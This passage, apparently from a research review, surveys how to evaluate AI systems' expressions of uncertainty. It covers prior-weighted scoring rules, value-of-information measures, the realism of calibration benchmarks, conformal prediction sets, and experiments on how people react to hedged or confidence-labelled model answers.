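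This prior would suit many AI answers badly. Acting on the claim "this medicine is safe" is the risky choice, so the threshold for acting should be high, but the prior puts only about a billionth of its weight above 0.9. If the claim were "this medicine is harmful", acting would mean avoiding the medicine, and a threshold of 0.9 would become 0.1. The Brier and log scores are the same for either phrasing, but anyone using an uneven weighting like this one has to state what acting means.

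If the prior is reversed so that it peaks at 0.9, the first of the two texts above still has the lower average loss, by about 0.01, because the reversed prior gives enough weight to thresholds below 0.85. A weighting reliably matches a reader's preference only if it is concentrated quite tightly around her own threshold.

To test their metrics, the researchers trained ten kinds of model, from logistic regression to neural networks, on five ordinary datasets with yes-or-no outcomes. They compared each metric's ranking of the models with the ranking by actual payoff, using Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings agree on every pair of models, 0 if they agree on half and −1 if they agree on none. The paper says 0.8 means agreement on 80% of pairs, but without ties it means 90%. Each cell shows the median over 100 repetitions.

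| Dataset | Log | Brier | ECE | AURC | Prior-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank marketing | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.40 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Heart disease | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.58 |
| Ionosphere (radar signals) | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.16 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| Mushrooms | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| Sonar | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.64 |

The new metric came first on all five sets, but the test favoured it because the researchers drew the payoff thresholds from the same prior that defines the metric. Its lead over the best conventional metric was only 0.03 to 0.09. The Brier and log scores did fairly well, though their weightings were supposedly unsuitable, and ECE did worse than both on every set.

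The differences were larger for other decisions. When users could choose not to rely on a numerical forecast, the prior-weighted metric had medians between 0.33 and 0.92. The log score had negative medians on two of the five datasets, so it ranked most pairs of models there in the wrong order. No metric was reliable for top-k selection. The version designed for it reached 1.00 on the mushroom data but only 0.09 on sonar and −0.11 on ionosphere.

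Three case studies used payoffs that the researchers had not designed. In the first, a wind farm sold electricity a day ahead and paid penalties for forecasting errors. The two prior-weighted metrics had the highest median agreement with profits, at 0.16 each, while the conventional metrics ranged from −0.24 to 0.09. Both new metrics' 5th to 95th percentile ranges include zero (−0.16 to 0.38 and −0.11 to 0.42), although the paper calls their agreement stable and positive. In the other two, the relevant prior-weighted metric agreed best with a lender's results on credit applications and second best with the returns from choosing personal loans.

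None of these experiments involved text or human readers. They show how metrics rank numerical predictions when the user follows them exactly.

### Is an even weighting a bad assumption?

Schneider and colleagues call the weightings behind accuracy, the Brier score and the log score "pathological" for three different reasons: accuracy puts all the weight on one case, the Brier score's constant weight is uninformative, and the log score puts unlimited weight on extreme thresholds. BAS would belong with the log score, since its weight grows without limit as t approaches 1.

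The objection to accuracy is convincing when one of a reader's two possible mistakes is worse than the other. The objection to extreme thresholds is partly right. A reader with a threshold of 0.001 will act on nearly anything, so she hardly needs a probability. But a threshold of 0.999 may be realistic for someone asking whether two drugs are safe together, and the difference between 0.99 and 0.9999 then determines whether she acts. How much such readers should count depends on how many there are and how much they could lose.

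Calling a constant weight pathological seems too strong, because a chatbot's developer may know almost nothing about its users' stakes. Wu and colleagues defend equal weights for general-purpose evaluation. Estienne and colleagues want a score that rewards confidence estimates for being useful at every rejection cost, which requires giving every cost some weight. A narrow prior can be worse than an even one if the narrow prior is wrong. Choosing a narrow prior also lets an evaluator favour a preferred model, a risk Schneider and colleagues acknowledge.

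Their sensitivity test weakens the charge further. They kept the yes-or-no metric's prior peaked at 0.1 but drew the actual thresholds from distributions that peaked at 0.2, 0.5 or 0.9. The metric's agreement with payoffs fell only slightly and remained among the best. This suggests that a poor choice of weighting, such as a wrongly guessed prior, does less damage than the word "pathological" implies, at least when ranking models like these. In a further test with more than two possible outcomes, the Brier score did about as well as the prior-weighted metric.

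A harder problem is that more than one weighting can be called neutral. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally when the costs of the two mistakes add up to 1. BAS weights them equally when the gain from a right answer is fixed at 1. The log score spreads its weight evenly over the logarithm of t/(1 − t), so thresholds where a mistake loses one to three times what a right answer gains get the same total weight as thresholds where it loses three to nine times as much. Each choice is reasonable, but the resulting penalties for confident errors range from mild to unlimited.

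An evaluator can plot the average loss at every threshold, without choosing how to weight them, in a graph called a Murphy diagram. If one text has the lower loss throughout, every proper score will rank it at least as high. If the lines cross, as they would at 0.85 for the two texts above, the ranking depends on the weighting, and the diagram shows which text is better for which readers. Schneider and colleagues recommend that published benchmarks keep the usual metrics, add prior-weighted ones for at least two kinds of decision, and state each prior.

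### The questions are an assumption too

A test score is also an average over questions, so the choice of questions acts as a second weighting. For example, on a mix of medical exam questions and competition mathematics, GPT-4o's average BAS would be positive only if at least 88% of the questions were medical. Changing the threshold weighting cannot correct for test questions that users would never ask.

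Devic, Srinivasan and colleagues (2025), in *From Calibration to Collaboration*, reviewed 40 papers that propose ways to estimate a language model's uncertainty with the stated aim of helping people make decisions. They used four criteria from earlier research on AI explanations to judge the 22 benchmarks that at least two of those papers used.

| Criterion | Benchmarks that meet it |
|---|---|
| 1. Has a real connection to a task for which someone might ask a language model for help | 6 |
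| 2. Meets the first criterion and has inputs like those people would really type | 5 |
| 3. Takes people notable effort, or people do it badly | 9 |
| Meets all three | 2 |
| 4. Bad decisions could have harmful consequences | 0 |

Only Natural Questions and NQ-Open, both based on real Google searches, met the first three criteria. TriviaQA, which supplied data for the linguistic calibration, LACIE and ECUAS experiments, failed the first. Devic and colleagues argue that people mostly need answers to such questions in quizzes, where they would not be allowed to use a chatbot. GSM8K failed the third because most users can solve school mathematics problems themselves.

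The lack of high stakes matters most for metrics like BAS. BAS gives much of its weight to readers who need to be almost certain before they act, but few people would need that much certainty about a trivia answer. The list did include two sets of medical exam questions, but wrong answers to those harm nobody. A model's confidence may also behave differently on the messier questions that patients and doctors ask.

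The benchmarks were narrow in other ways. Seventeen used factual or commonsense questions, although one study of real chatbot conversations found that only 6.3% of requests were factual questions. Fifteen had a fixed set of answer options, which users rarely supply. Only one deliberately included questions with more than one defensible answer. The rest therefore could not test whether a model conveys uncertainty that more knowledge would not remove, such as uncertainty about whether a patient with ambiguous symptoms has flu or an allergy.

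Many methods also learn a correction from one set of questions, and the correction may not work on another. Of the 19 surveyed papers whose methods learned from data this way, only 10 tested them on a different kind of question. Wu and colleagues' recalibration on SimpleQA has the same limitation.

These counts depend on judgement, particularly about which tasks are real, and requiring at least two papers to have used a benchmark would exclude newer and more realistic ones. To the objection that simple benchmarks are cheap and let researchers improve their methods quickly, Devic and colleagues reply that deploying a poor system can cost more in the end. Their example is a tool from the healthcare software company Epic for detecting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It performed poorly in use, and clinicians trusted it so little that they tried to keep it out of their decisions.

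## Measuring a text by the value of its information

The scores described so far depend on what readers believe after reading a text, so a reader who misunderstands the text worsens its score. Value of information instead measures how much a signal, such as a chart, a prediction, an explanation or a piece of prose, would help an ideal decision maker who understands it perfectly and makes the best use of it. It is the gain in her expected payoff over deciding without the signal.

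### The ideal payoff with and without a signal

Wu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization*, applied this idea to charts. Their ideal decision maker, whom they call the rational agent, knows how often each signal v occurs together with each state of the world y. If S(a, y) is her payoff from action a, and E stands for an expected value, two quantities describe how well she can do:

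- The rational baseline is her best expected payoff without the signal: R₀ = max over a of E[S(a, y)].
- The rational benchmark is her best expected payoff with it: R_V = the average over v of (max over a of E[S(a, y) | v]).

The value of information is R_V − R₀. It is never negative, because she can always ignore the signal.

In their example, someone has to decide each evening whether to salt a car park. Salting loses 10 if the night doesn't freeze, and not salting loses 100 if it does, so salting is the better choice when the chance of frost is above about 9%. The expected low is always 5°C, but the uncertainty around it varies, and the chance of frost is equally likely to be 0.6%, 4.8%, 10.6% or 15.9%. The average chance is 8%, so without a chart the best policy is never to salt, which loses 7.96 per night on average. With a chart that shows the uncertainty, the ideal decision maker salts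 on the two riskier kinds of night and loses 5.69 on average, so the chart is worth 2.27 per night. A chart that shows only the expected low is worth nothing, because the expected low is the same every night.

Researchers can do this calculation before running an experiment. If participants earn $1 per night plus one cent per point, an ideal participant earns about 92 cents without looking at the chart and 94 cents after looking at it, so real participants have little reason to look.

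### The three texts and a reader who knows their record

Suppose the reader in the earlier example knows that 80 of the 100 claims are true and how often each wording goes with a true claim. The last column shows the payoff of a trusting reader, who takes the wording at face value.

| Text | Value of information, t = 0.5 | Value of information, t = 0.85 | Trusting reader's payoff, t = 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|
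| Flat | 0 | 0 | −0.33 |
| Uniformly hedged | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Selectively hedged | 0 | 0.17 | 0.17 |

At t = 0.5, the ideal reader would act on every claim even without a text, and no text gives her a reason to skip one, so no text has any value. At t = 0.85, she would act on nothing without a text, and only the selective hedges let her pick out the claims worth acting on. The flat text words every claim the same way, so it cannot help her choose between them. It does not hurt her either, because she knows that its confident wording means an 80% chance that a claim is true.

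The selectively hedged text is worth most, 0.25 per claim, at t = 0.8, where a reader without it would be indifferent between acting and not acting. For the Brier score with its sign reversed, the text's value is its resolution, 0.01. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* that for the log score, the value of a signal is its mutual information with the outcome.

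Value of information measures what someone could learn from a text, so it does not penalise misleading wording that an ideal reader could decode. If a text calls all 80 true claims false and all 20 false claims true, an ideal reader with t = 0.85 reverses every statement and earns 0.80 per claim, the most anyone could. A trusting reader acts on the 20 false claims and loses 1.13 per claim. The measure does not reward clarity either, since a plain-language version of a technical note cannot be worth more to an ideal reader than the note itself. A value of zero therefore means that no real reader who knows the same things as the ideal reader can reliably gain from the text, but a high value shows only that a gain is possible.

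The value also depends on the decision. Sometimes one signal is worth at least as much as another for every possible decision, a relation that statisticians call the Blackwell order. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) note in *Explanations are a Means to an End* that, to check this for claims that are either true or false, comparing the two signals at every action threshold is enough. By this test, the selectively hedged text ranks above the other two. The pair of calibrated texts whose payoffs crossed at t = 0.85 cannot be ranked.

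### What a signal adds to what the reader knows

A reader who already knew which 50 claims were the reliable ones would gain nothing from the selective hedges. To measure what a signal adds for a particular person, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, start from the decisions D that the person makes without it. Any information she used should show up in those decisions. The added value of the signal V is

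R(D and V) − R(D),

where R is the best expected payoff of an ideal decision maker who sees only what is in the brackets.

The added value can also be larger than the signal's value on its own. In an example from Amin and colleagues, a disease affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI system, working from separate evidence, each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. A flag from only one of them raises the probability of disease to 6.5%, while flags from both raise it to 83.1%. If treatment makes sense only above 50%, neither signal has any value alone, but the two together do because a patient flagged by both should be treated.

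Guo and colleagues tested their measure in a preregistered experiment on house prices. Each of 421 people guessed the prices of 12 houses from six features, then revised the guesses after seeing an AI system's predictions. They made two of the features hard to interpret by giving them meaningless names and rescaling their values. One AI system used all six features, with noise added to lower its accuracy, and the other used only the four that people could understand. The two systems were about equally accurate, but the first could improve people's guesses more.

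The experiment also varied the explanations. One group saw only the prediction. A second also saw how much each feature had raised or lowered it, calculated with a common method called SHAP. A third saw the SHAP figures with highlights on the features that gave the prediction most of its added value over human guesses.

| Measure | AI with six features | AI with four features |
|---|---|---|
| Average error of the AI alone | 14.3% | 14.5% |
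| Added value over people's guesses, in points of error | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| Fall in people's error, all conditions, in points | 6.2 | 6.0 |
| Fall in people's error with highlights, in points | 6.9 | 5.3 |

The highlights helped with the six-feature AI. Without them, error fell by 5.9 points with SHAP alone and 6.0 with no explanation. The evidence that added value predicts which AI will help more is weaker. Across all conditions, the reductions in error with the two AIs differed by only 0.3 points, with overlapping 95% intervals. If the averages weight the three conditions equally, error without highlights fell by about 6.3 points with the four-feature AI and 5.9 with the six-feature AI. The six-feature AI, which had more information to add, therefore helped more only when the display included highlights.

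Guo and colleagues also analysed existing data on chest X-rays. Five image models and radiologists' written reports each provided evidence about the results of two blood tests for heart problems. Combining the reports with any one of the models gave more value than either alone. This analysis did not test AI-written text, because people wrote the reports and the models' signals were predictions.

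In data from 5,524 people who judged whether videos were deepfakes, the AI's predictions held about 65% of the total value available and people's own judgements about 15%. Judgements made after seeing the predictions held only about 30%, so people left much of the predictions' value unused. *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (Guo, Hartline and colleagues, 2024) had identified one reason in the same data. Of seven video features, the AI made the best use of a flickering face and people made the worst use of it. People used the flicker somewhat better after seeing the AI's prediction, but still much less well than the AI did.

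### Three ways to lose a payoff

When a reader does badly, the text may have carried too little information, she may have formed the wrong belief, or she may have chosen a bad action despite having the right belief. Comparing three payoffs separates these failures: the ideal reader's payoff, the payoff from the best action given the real reader's beliefs, and the real reader's actual payoff. The table compares three readers with t = 0.85.

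| Text and reader | Ideal payoff | Payoff implied by her beliefs | Actual payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniformly hedged; believes every claim at 0.8 and acts on none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Selectively hedged; believes every claim at 0.95 and acts on all | 0.17 | −0.33 | −0.33 |
| Selectively hedged; believes claims at 0.9 or 0.7 and acts on all | 0.17 | 0.17 | −0.33 |

The first reader makes no mistake, but her text is worth 0.17 less than the selectively hedged one. The second misreads the hedges, and clearer wording might help her. The third understands the hedges but acts on claims that are too risky for her, so rewording the text may not help. She may need to see how much she would lose by being wrong.

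The researcher has to ask the last two readers for their beliefs to tell them apart, because both act on every claim and lose the same amount. The original method of Wu and colleagues (2023) needs only actions and outcomes. It groups the cases in which people took the same action and calculates the payoff from the best action for each group. The gap between the ideal payoff and this recalculated payoff measures the loss from failing to distinguish cases that the signal distinguished. The gap between the recalculated payoff and the actual payoff combines the losses from wrong beliefs and bad choices. A reader who believes 0.6 where she should believe 0.8, and 0.4 where she should believe 0.2, has distinguished the cases, so any resulting loss falls in the second gap. Wu and colleagues warn that yes-or-no actions make the split imprecise, because many different beliefs lead to the same action.

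The LACIE study reports enough detail to try this method on prose. In its trivia game, workers accepted or rejected AI-written answers, and the baseline was to reject every answer. When they judged the trained model's answers, the workers beat the baseline by 11 points, and no other use of their verdicts would have earned more. For the original model's answers, even the best use of their verdicts would only have matched the baseline, so the verdicts contained nothing useful for this decision. These figures are rough because there were only five workers. They also do not show how much useful information in the wording the workers missed, because the ideal payoff is unknown.

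*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) adapts the method to people who receive an AI recommendation and can follow it or keep their own answer. The baseline is the payoff from always following the AI or always keeping the person's answer, whichever is higher. The benchmark is the payoff from choosing ideally between the two in each case. People can fall short of the benchmark by following the AI too often or too rarely, or by following it in the wrong cases. The paper separates these two losses by calculating the payoff for an ideal decision maker who had to follow the AI exactly as often as the person did.

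They reanalysed three experiments, all of which used AI recommendations or risk predictions, some with explanations:

- On multiple-choice questions from a law school admission test, people working with the AI did better than either alone, but far below the benchmark. They followed the AI too often, as the original researchers had suspected, but this accounted for very little of the loss. Nearly all of it came from following the AI on the wrong questions.
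- When people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, the AI was so much better than they were that always following it beat nearly every group. Even an ideal combination of the two would have added little, so the experiment had almost no chance of showing that people and AI do better together.
- When people assessed whether defendants would be arrested again, their probabilities earned higher payoffs than their yes-or-no answers to the same question. Since an ideal decision maker would derive the answer from the probability, this suggests that some people acted badly on reasonable beliefs.

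### Why an explanation can help people but not an ideal reader

An AI explanation usually describes how the system got from its input to its prediction. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo et al.) proves that such an explanation has no value to an ideal decision maker who already has the input and the prediction, because she could work it out herself. Anyone who expects the explanation to help people therefore assumes that they miss something in the input. At most, an explanation could help them extract everything the input contains, so the paper uses the value of the input as an upper limit on the value of the explanation.

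They applied this to two earlier experiments in which people judged texts and the AI supplied predictions and explanations rather than prose. In the first, the hotel-review experiment, people's judgements without an explanation captured only about a fifth of the value in the reviews. Highlighting the words that had influenced the AI raised accuracy by 10 percentage points (95% interval 7 to 13), and showing similar reviews raised it by 8 (4 to 11). Highlighting random words also raised it by 7 points (3 to 10), although those highlights could not have contained any information about the review. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from something other than the content of the explanations, such as closer attention or more trust in an AI that was better at the task than the people were.

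In the second experiment, people judged whether product reviews were positive. The explanations added almost no information beyond people's own judgements, and their measured effects were between −2 and +1 points. Guo and colleagues argue that a pilot study without explanations could have predicted this.

Another test used explanations that contained more than the simulated people could use. The task was to judge whether a model had been trained on toxic comments, and the explanations listed between one and five of the model's most important internal features. For an ideal decision maker, the value of the explanation stopped rising after three features. The simulated human, the language model Qwen3-14B, gained 2 points of accuracy from three features and 4 points from five. Training it to use the first three better might have worked as well as showing it all five.

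### Estimating the ideal when every text is different

All these calculations require knowing how often each signal occurs with each outcome, which is hard for prose because hardly any paragraph occurs twice. If each text in a sample appears only once, an ideal reader who has memorised the sample knows every outcome, so every text seems to have the maximum value. The 2024 work on reliance treats this figure as an upper bound. For a lower bound, it groups similar signals and calculates the best action for each group.

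*Explanations are a Means to an End* puts similar texts into groups. It chooses the number of groups that gives the highest payoff, as long as the payoff on new data is no more than 0.01 lower than on the data used for fitting. The estimate therefore depends on which texts count as similar. If "probably safe" and "safe" are grouped together because they are about the same medicine, the grouping removes the difference that a study of hedging needs to measure. Grouping claims by the belief they induce would keep that difference, but the result would be the value of the text as real readers understand it, not its value to an ideal reader.

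### Counting the same evidence twice

An ideal reader also knows which parts of a text repeat what she has already learned. A real reader may not. If a chatbot agrees with an article she read yesterday, she may treat this as independent confirmation even though the chatbot drew on the same article. Economists call this mistake correlation neglect. For squared error and log loss, Amin and colleagues prove that

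gain from AI help = added value of the AI's information − penalty for using it badly.

The penalty is the average distance between the ideal decision and the one the person makes. When the penalty exceeds the added value, the person would do better without the AI.

Their model of correlation neglect represents knowledge as pieces of evidence drawn from a common pool. The overlap λ is the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. Suppose a reader wants to estimate a quantity and has four pieces of evidence, each with an error variance of 1. Her initial belief also has a variance of 1. The AI gives her the average of two pieces of evidence, and the table shows her expected squared error.

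| The AI's two pieces | Overlap λ | Without the AI | Ideal use of the AI | Treating the AI as independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both new to her | 0 | 0.200 | 0.143 | 0.143 |
| One new, one known | 0.5 | 0.200 | 0.179 | 0.184 |
| Both known | 1 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.224 |

In the last row, the AI's information has no added value, and the reader does worse with it because she counts two pieces of evidence twice. From the formulas of the model, it follows that AI help makes her worse off whenever

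λ > ½(1 + b/a),

where a is the precision (1 divided by the variance) of her own estimate and b is the precision of the AI's signal. Here a is 5 and b is 2, so the limit is 0.7. Overlap below one half never hurts her, whereas above one half a weak AI can do harm that a stronger one would not.

Amin and colleagues find three patterns as AI systems improve. With low overlap, the person benefits from the start. With intermediate overlap, a weak AI makes her decisions worse until it is good enough to compensate for the double counting. With high overlap, she should never decide with its help, and the best arrangement switches directly from the person deciding alone to the AI deciding alone. In all three, the AI alone eventually does best if people do not learn to use it better. These results are theoretical and based on abstract signals and one specific mistake. People reading prose may make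 other mistakes that offset it, such as giving a chatbot's evidence too little weight because they distrust it.

### Prediction sets

Some systems express uncertainty by listing several possible answers. Conformal prediction is a method for building such lists so that they contain the right answer a chosen share of the time, such as 90%. In its common form, it has four steps:

1. A model gives a probability to every possible answer.
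2. For a set of cases that the model has not trained on, whose true answers are known, the method calculates 1 minus the probability the model gave to the true answer.
3. It finds a cutoff that about 90% of these scores do not exceed.
4. For a new case, it lists every answer whose score is no higher than the cutoff.

The score of the new case's true answer is then equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all the scores, so it falls within the cutoff at least 90% of the time. This works even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate, but the new case has to be exchangeable with the earlier ones, meaning that the order in which they arrived makes no difference.

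Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* that this guarantee may not match what a decision maker needs. It holds on average, not for each case. If nine in ten patients have common conditions and the list includes the correct condition for 95% of them, it can do so for only 45% of the rest and still reach 90% overall. A list of every possible condition would also satisfy the guarantee. More important for a decision, the list does not show which of its conditions are more likely.

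Suppose a doctor sees photographs of two equally common kinds of rash. The first kind has a 15% chance of being Lyme disease and an 85% chance of being pityriasis rosea, a harmless rash. For the second kind, the chances are reversed. If the model's probabilities are correct and the target is 90%, the cutoff is 0.85 and every list includes both conditions. The list always contains the correct diagnosis, but its value is zero because it is the same for every patient. If treating for Lyme disease has a threshold of t = 0.5, a doctor who saw the probabilities would treat only the second kind and gain an average of 0.35 per patient.

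A list can still help a real doctor by reminding her of a condition she had not considered, and a longer list can be a sign that the case is difficult. She may also be able to choose from the list using information the model lacks, such as a recent tick bite. Hullman and colleagues analyse predictions, not prose, but an AI answer that names three possible causes without ranking them leaves its reader with the same problem. They note that prediction sets are optimal for a decision maker who wants to make the worst possible outcome as good as it can be. If untreated Lyme disease is the worst outcome, a doctor with this goal would treat for it whenever it was on the list, whether its chance was 15% or 85%.

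## What people believe and do when answers are hedged

Most of the metrics are calculated as if readers take wording at face value, while value of information is calculated as if they know exactly how far to trust that wording. Experiments show that real readers often do neither.

### The model's confidence and the reader's

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues compared three language models' confidence in their answers with the confidence people had in those answers after reading the models' explanations. People's confidence was generally less well calibrated than the models' own, and it distinguished right answers from wrong ones less accurately.

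The researchers then tested a rule that chose the type of explanation according to the model's confidence. They applied it to judgements from their second experiment and compared the results with those for ordinary explanations from the first. Both gaps narrowed for all three models, although people usually remained less well calibrated than the models. Ordinary explanations had therefore left out some information about the models' confidence that readers could have used. Because the rule selected from existing judgements, the result does not show how people would react to a system that always worded its explanations this way.

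Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested hedges such as "I'm not sure, but". *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* reports that these hedges lowered people's confidence and made them accept answers less often. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, add that the phrase reduced reliance on wrong answers and that an impersonal version ("there is an uncertainty, but") was less effective.

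The choice of phrase can matter a great deal. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) lists how often raters relied on an answer after different openings:

| Opening | Relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not completely sure, maybe it's" | 0% |
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm not entirely sure, maybe it's" | 8% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

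Every figure in the full list is a multiple of 4%, which suggests about 25 judgements per phrase. With so few, the gap between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" may be due to chance. The larger pattern is clearer, with no phrase between 16% and 52%. Most phrases drew a nearly all-or-nothing response, though "pretty sure" split the raters nearly in half.

### Hedges placed by someone who knows the answer

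*Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* tested hedges in a puzzle game. A person tells an AI system which of 24 similar-looking pieces to place, and the system often picks the wrong one because the description fits several. The researchers showed recorded exchanges to 210 adults in the UK, who took the role of the person giving instructions. For each placement, participants rated how likely the piece was to be right and how confident the system's message sounded, both from 0 to 100. They also chose whether to proceed, undo the move, give a clearer instruction or ask the system to explain. They earned £12.50 an hour regardless of their answers.

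Each participant saw one of five versions. In the third, the researchers added a hedge to about half of the placements they knew were wrong. In the last, the system's own uncertainty determined where the hedges went.

| Version | Sounded confident | Belief that the piece was right | Accepted right pieces | Accepted wrong pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original message | 85.5 | 77.6 | 79% | 78% |
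| With a precise description of the piece | 85.7 | 67.3 | 79% | 57% |
| With a description, and hedges on wrong pieces | 58.5 | 56.1 | 74% | 36% |
| Original message, with the board visible | 83.3 | 53.7 | 65% | 30% |
| With a description, and the system's own hedges | 56.6 | 61.5 | 60% | 50% |

About 36% of the pieces were right, but people who saw the original messages accepted right and wrong pieces at almost the same rate. Precise descriptions helped even though they expressed no uncertainty, because people could compare them with the instruction. Adding hedges to the descriptions of wrong pieces then cut acceptance of those pieces from 59% to 34%. Acceptance of right pieces fell from 79% to 74%, which was not statistically significant.

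On the hedged placements, the messages sounded 50 points less confident (36 instead of 86), but people's belief that the piece was right fell by only 17 points, from 63 to 46. Reader-based scores need this belief, whereas a lexicon of hedges measures something closer to how confident a sentence sounds. For a wrong piece, the Brier score is 0.21 using people's belief (0.46), but would be 0.13 using how confident the message sounded (0.36). This difference isn't necessarily a mistake by the readers, because they also had other evidence, including the description of the piece.

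### Hedges placed by the system itself

In ordinary use, hedges have to be added without knowing which answers are wrong. For the last version of the puzzle study, the researchers had the model give a probability for each piece and added a hedge when the probabilities were widely spread. They set the cutoff so that hedges would be about as common as errors across the recorded games.

Of the 42 placements that this rule hedged, 29 (69%) were wrong. But about 64% of all placements in the study were wrong, so hedging at random would have done almost as well. On these placements, the model's stated probabilities had an AUROC of 0.5, which is no better than guessing.

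Compared with descriptions alone, the hedges had these effects:

| Placement | Accepted without hedges | Accepted with the system's hedges |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, and hedged | 57% | 41% |
| Right, but hedged | 87% | 49% |
| Wrong, but not hedged | 56% | 62% |
| Right, and not hedged | 69% | 72% |

People became much less likely to accept correct pieces that carried a hedge. They also accepted slightly more of the errors that the system failed to hedge, perhaps because the missing hedge reassured them. These figures are uncertain. Neither the 16-point drop for hedged errors nor the drop across all correct pieces was statistically significant, and the researchers did not test the fall from 87% to 49% separately.

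Whether a hedge helps depends on how often it falls on an error, how people react and what each mistake costs. Let π be the share of hedges that fall on wrong answers. Suppose a hedge lowers acceptance of wrong answers by d_W and of right answers by d_R. With the payoffs used earlier, where accepting a right answer gains 1 and accepting a wrong one loses t/(1 − t), the average gain from a hedge is

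π · d_W · t/(1 − t) − (1 − π) · d_R.

If every hedge falls on an error, the second term disappears and hedging helps at any threshold above zero. If people reacted as they did to the system's hedges, with d_W = 0.16 and d_R = 0.38, hedges would have to be right more often than this:

| Action threshold t | Loss from accepting a wrong answer | Share of hedges that must fall on errors |
|---|---|---|
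| 0.2 | 0.25 | 90% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 70% |
| 0.8 | 4 | 37% |

By this calculation, the system's hedges fell just short of helping readers at t = 0.5 and would have helped those with higher thresholds, but the calculation leaves out the errors that carried no hedge. Across all placements, the system's hedges gave a better average payoff than descriptions alone only at thresholds above about 0.6. Readers with thresholds that high would have done better still by rejecting everything, because accepting pieces lost on average at thresholds above 0.40 with the system's hedges and above 0.44 with descriptions alone. Placing hedges on actual errors raised that limit to 0.53.

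These payoffs are only a guide, since undoing a move or asking a question has its own drawbacks. The experiment also used an unusually poor signal. The same stated probabilities had an AUROC of 0.65 across all the recorded games, so a system might place hedges better elsewhere.

### Uncertainty at three levels of detail

A longer answer can show uncertainty about the whole reply, each step of the reasoning or individual words. Villavicencio and colleagues compared these options with 192 people in the United States who had an undergraduate degree and did not have medical jobs. Each participant answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions with the help of replies from GPT-4o mini. Half of those replies were correct. Participants could follow links or search the web before answering, and they earned $12 an hour whether or not they answered correctly.

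One group saw no information about uncertainty. Each of the others saw a single score for the reply, a diagram with a score for each reasoning step, or shading on words the model had given a low probability.

| Display | Agreed with right replies | Agreed with wrong replies | Correct answers | Confidence in own answer (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 83% | 52% | 66% | 4.25 |
| Whole reply | 77% | 55% | 62% | 4.09 |
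| Reasoning steps | 82% | 52% | 65% | 3.96 |
| Words | 89% | 57% | 65% | 4.16 |

No display significantly changed accuracy. Shading words raised overall agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%, and the increase was similar for right and wrong replies. Because there were equal numbers of each, the two effects on accuracy nearly cancelled out. The extra agreement would harm a reader who loses more from a wrong answer than she gains from a right one.

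The diagram of reasoning steps affected checking instead. The estimated rate of link clicks fell from 56% to 32%, and that of web searches from 34% to 25%. The researchers suggest that people used the diagram as a substitute for checking elsewhere. (Another analysis in the paper puts the link-click rate in this group at only 12% for right replies and 20% for wrong ones, so the size of the drop is unclear.)

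Metrics with only two actions, accepting or rejecting, do not record such a change unless rejecting means looking something up. ECUAS allows for this through its rejection cost γ, but it assumes that the reader then makes no mistake. In this experiment, people could search the web and still answered more than a third of the questions incorrectly. If a lookup leads to a wrong answer with probability r, rejecting costs γ + r on average, and the reader should accept an answer when

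p ≥ 1 − γ − r.

With γ = 0.05 and r = 0.2, her threshold falls from 0.95 to 0.75. A metric based on perfect lookups would score her too highly for rejecting answers.

Each display used its own method of estimating uncertainty and its own graphic, as the researchers acknowledge, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of the level of detail. They also left the estimates uncalibrated to reflect what current systems might show, so better-calibrated estimates could have different effects.

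### Seeing an answer and its stated confidence

Devic and colleagues recommend testing whether uncertainty estimates help people by comparing three groups, who receive no AI advice, advice alone, or advice with its uncertainty. An experiment by Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, comes close to this design. Their analysis covers 1,161 people, who each answered ten yes-or-no reasoning questions built from facts in an online database and estimated the probability that each answer was right. They could then revise their answers and probabilities after seeing nothing new, a model's answer, or the model's answer and stated confidence. The models were GPT-4o, o1 and Llama 3.1.

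| Shown before revising | Accuracy, before and after | Average confidence, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 64.8%, 65.2% | 68.1%, 69.2% |
| The model's answer | 63.0%, 69.0% | 66.7%, 77.7% |
| The model's answer and confidence | 62.4%, 69.9% | 68.5%, 84.5% |

Seeing the model's answer made people more accurate, but their confidence rose by more than their accuracy. Also seeing the model's confidence did not significantly improve their accuracy further, and it made them significantly more overconfident.

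Part of the reason is that when a model's stated confidence was 90% or lower, its answer was right only about half the time. Seeing such an answer slightly lowered people's estimated accuracy and raised their overconfidence by 13 points, or 16 when they also saw the stated confidence. Answers with a stated confidence above 90% were right 77% to 80% of the time. People who trusted the numbers became overconfident, but a reader who knew the models' record could have used them to tell which answers were more likely to be right.

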